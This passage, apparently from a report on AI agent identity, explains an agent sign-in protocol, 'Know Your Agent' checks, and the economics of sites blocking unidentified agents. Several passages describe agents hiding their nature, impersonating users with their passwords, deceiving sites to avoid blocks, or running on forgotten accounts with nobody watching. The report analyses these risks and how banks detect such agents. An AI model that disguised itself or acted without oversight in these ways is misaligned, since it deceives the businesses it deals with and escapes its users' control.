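1. The agent reads a file called poppy.json on the hotel's website. The file lists the permissions on offer and says where users sign in. The agent checks that the sign-in service really belongs to the hotel.
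2. The agent uses its secret key to sign a request for a session, and the hotel checks the signature with a matching public key. The hotel now knows which agent is visiting, but not for whom. The agent can already do whatever the hotel allows guests to do.
3. The user signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The agent never needs to see the password, although a company can also choose to accept agents that sign in with one.
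4. The hotel gives the agent an access token, a temporary digital pass that works only with the agent's key. Each request, including each retry, needs a new proof that the sender holds the key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it.
5. The hotel sends the exact change and its price. The user approves that version, and the agent confirms it. If the price then rises, the agent needs a new approval.
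6. The user or the hotel can withdraw the agent's access at any time.

Step 5 uses an extension to the October draft. Park lists signed approvals, and payments that depend on them, among the features to come after version 1.0.

Several details would make failed attempts less harmful. If the agent resends a message in a conversation with the company, the company can recognise it as a repeat, much as it would with an idempotency key. The file can also mark which permissions allow irreversible changes. Agents in Li's tests were no more careful with irreversible actions, but a developer could use the mark to make the harness stop and ask the user. Each company receives a different ID for the same user, so two shops can't compare IDs to find out they have banned the same person.

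### The five Know Your Agent checks

A bank can learn only some of what it wants to know about an agent from a signature and a login. Gong divides "Know Your Agent" into five checks. The table lists the question behind each check and how a shopping assistant and an unattended agent might answer it.

| Check | Question | Shopping assistant | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | Its maker and its user | It may have a permanent key, but no legal person |
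| Capability | What can it technically do? | Its maker can supply test results | It can describe itself, but nobody vouches for the description |
| Authority | What may it do? | Whatever its user has permitted, up to a set limit | Nobody has given it permission |
| Provenance | How did this action come about? | A log leads back to the user's request | A log leads back to the agent's own decision |
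| Recourse | Who can stop it, dispute its actions or put things right? | Its user or its maker | A host may be able to switch it off, but nobody will pay for the damage |

Gong stresses that "capability is not authority". An agent may be able to make a transfer without having permission to do so. A better model would help an unattended agent with the capability check, but not with authority or recourse.

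Poppy doesn't fully solve the recourse problem, even for agents with users. Neely (2026) observes in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a protocol can define who is allowed in, but doesn't by itself establish who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Banks, customers and AI companies would still have to settle Wurster's question about liability in contracts, or governments would have to settle it in law.

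An unattended agent could instead register on a blockchain, which doesn't require a legal person. Gong discusses ERC-8004, a standard for registries that record agents' identities and reputations. One study that Gong cites found that many entries were placeholders rather than working agents, and another found that few agents had much of a record, so a shop would learn little from such entries. *Agent Auth Protocol*, another proposed standard, is meant to give unattended agents their own identities. At present they have to impersonate people to use a service. With their own identities, they could identify themselves as agents, but a company could still refuse them because there would be nobody to hold responsible.

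### What a split web would mean for an agent on its own

If most honest agents identify themselves, the rest will look worse even if their behaviour doesn't change. For example, the shop that makes $8 on an honest order for printer paper and loses $32 on a fraudulent one breaks even when 20% of orders are fraudulent. If agents place 1,000 orders and 100 are fraudulent, the shop makes $4,000 and has no reason to block agents.

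Suppose that 720 of the 900 honest orders move to a separate entrance for identified agents. Of the 280 orders that remain, 100 are fraudulent, or 36%. The shop loses $1,760 on those 280 orders and would do better to refuse them all. Even if half of the fraudsters also got through the new entrance, 22% of the remaining orders would be fraudulent, still too many for the shop to accept. An honest unattended agent would lose its access because other honest agents had left.

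The split would also change the consequences of retrying. If an identified agent keeps getting a form wrong, the company can ask its user for the right details, charge the user for any damage or reduce the agent's permissions. With an unknown visitor, the company can do little except ignore the failures or block the visitor. In the earlier model, a 20% risk of a ban after each failure gave the weak agent a 0.04% chance of completing a five-step task and the strong agent a 78% chance. If identification cut that risk to 1%, their chances would rise to 42% and 99%.

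Identification can also make it easier for a site to block all of a particular maker's agents with one rule, whether to punish the misbehaviour of a few or to favour a competitor. An unattended agent would be less likely to be blocked this way if it looked like an ordinary visitor, but it might have to deceive the site to do so.

An agent with thin profits may have to stop even if only some marketplaces shut it out. Suppose the freelance agent earns its $60 a day equally from ten marketplaces and spends $40 a day on its model. If three marketplaces shut out unidentified agents, it earns $42 and still covers its expenses. If a fourth does the same, it earns $36 and starts to use up its savings.

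The agent might pay a person to sponsor it, but its surplus is $20 a day, so it couldn't afford to pay more than that. The sponsor could withdraw the agent's access and would be responsible for its mistakes, so the agent would no longer be fully unattended. This option is more promising for an honest agent than for one with something to hide, because a sponsor who knew about the risk would charge more or refuse.

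### Why the doors may not stay closed

Companies that block agents can lose paying customers. Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by saying that turning away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). Ginzburg adds that the company may never notice the loss. An agent that can't book a flight on one site will book it on another, and its user may never learn that the first site was an option. The agent may also remember which site worked and go straight there next time.

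Ginzburg gives no sales figures for this effect, and it will vary between companies. Someone who wants a particular item from Amazon can still order it by hand, while a small airline may be easier to replace. Neely suggests that some blocks could be a negotiating position, since Yelp has already named a condition for letting agents in. If so, more sites would offer paid access to agents whose makers can sign a contract, but little would change for unattended agents.

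Blocks also work poorly against agents that hide. Ginzburg complains that current defences "filter for honesty rather than for risk". A site can easily reject an agent that announces itself, but an agent that opens an ordinary browser and types in its user's password may get through. This gives developers a reason to make their agents harder to recognise. Banks look for these agents after they get in, using details such as the network address, the device and where the visitor paused or clicked.

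That kind of search produces many false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose agents make 100 of a bank's million logins, and its software catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 logins by people. It would also flag about 1,000 logins by people, so more than 90% of the flagged logins would belong to ordinary customers. The bank can't sensibly close all those accounts, but it could ask each customer to confirm the login on their phone. Someone using an AI assistant can do that in a few seconds, while an agent working alone with a stolen password would probably fail.

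An unattended agent may still get access through a person without stealing anything. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, signing in can give an agent access that lasts until the user or the company withdraws it. Suppose a user connects an agent to ten shops and then forgets about it. If something other than the user pays for the agent's computing, it could keep using those accounts with nobody watching, and each shop would still see an identified agent with a real customer. A shop could limit this by making permissions expire after a month. It could also require the user to approve each purchase, so that a forgotten agent could still look at old orders but couldn't place new ones.
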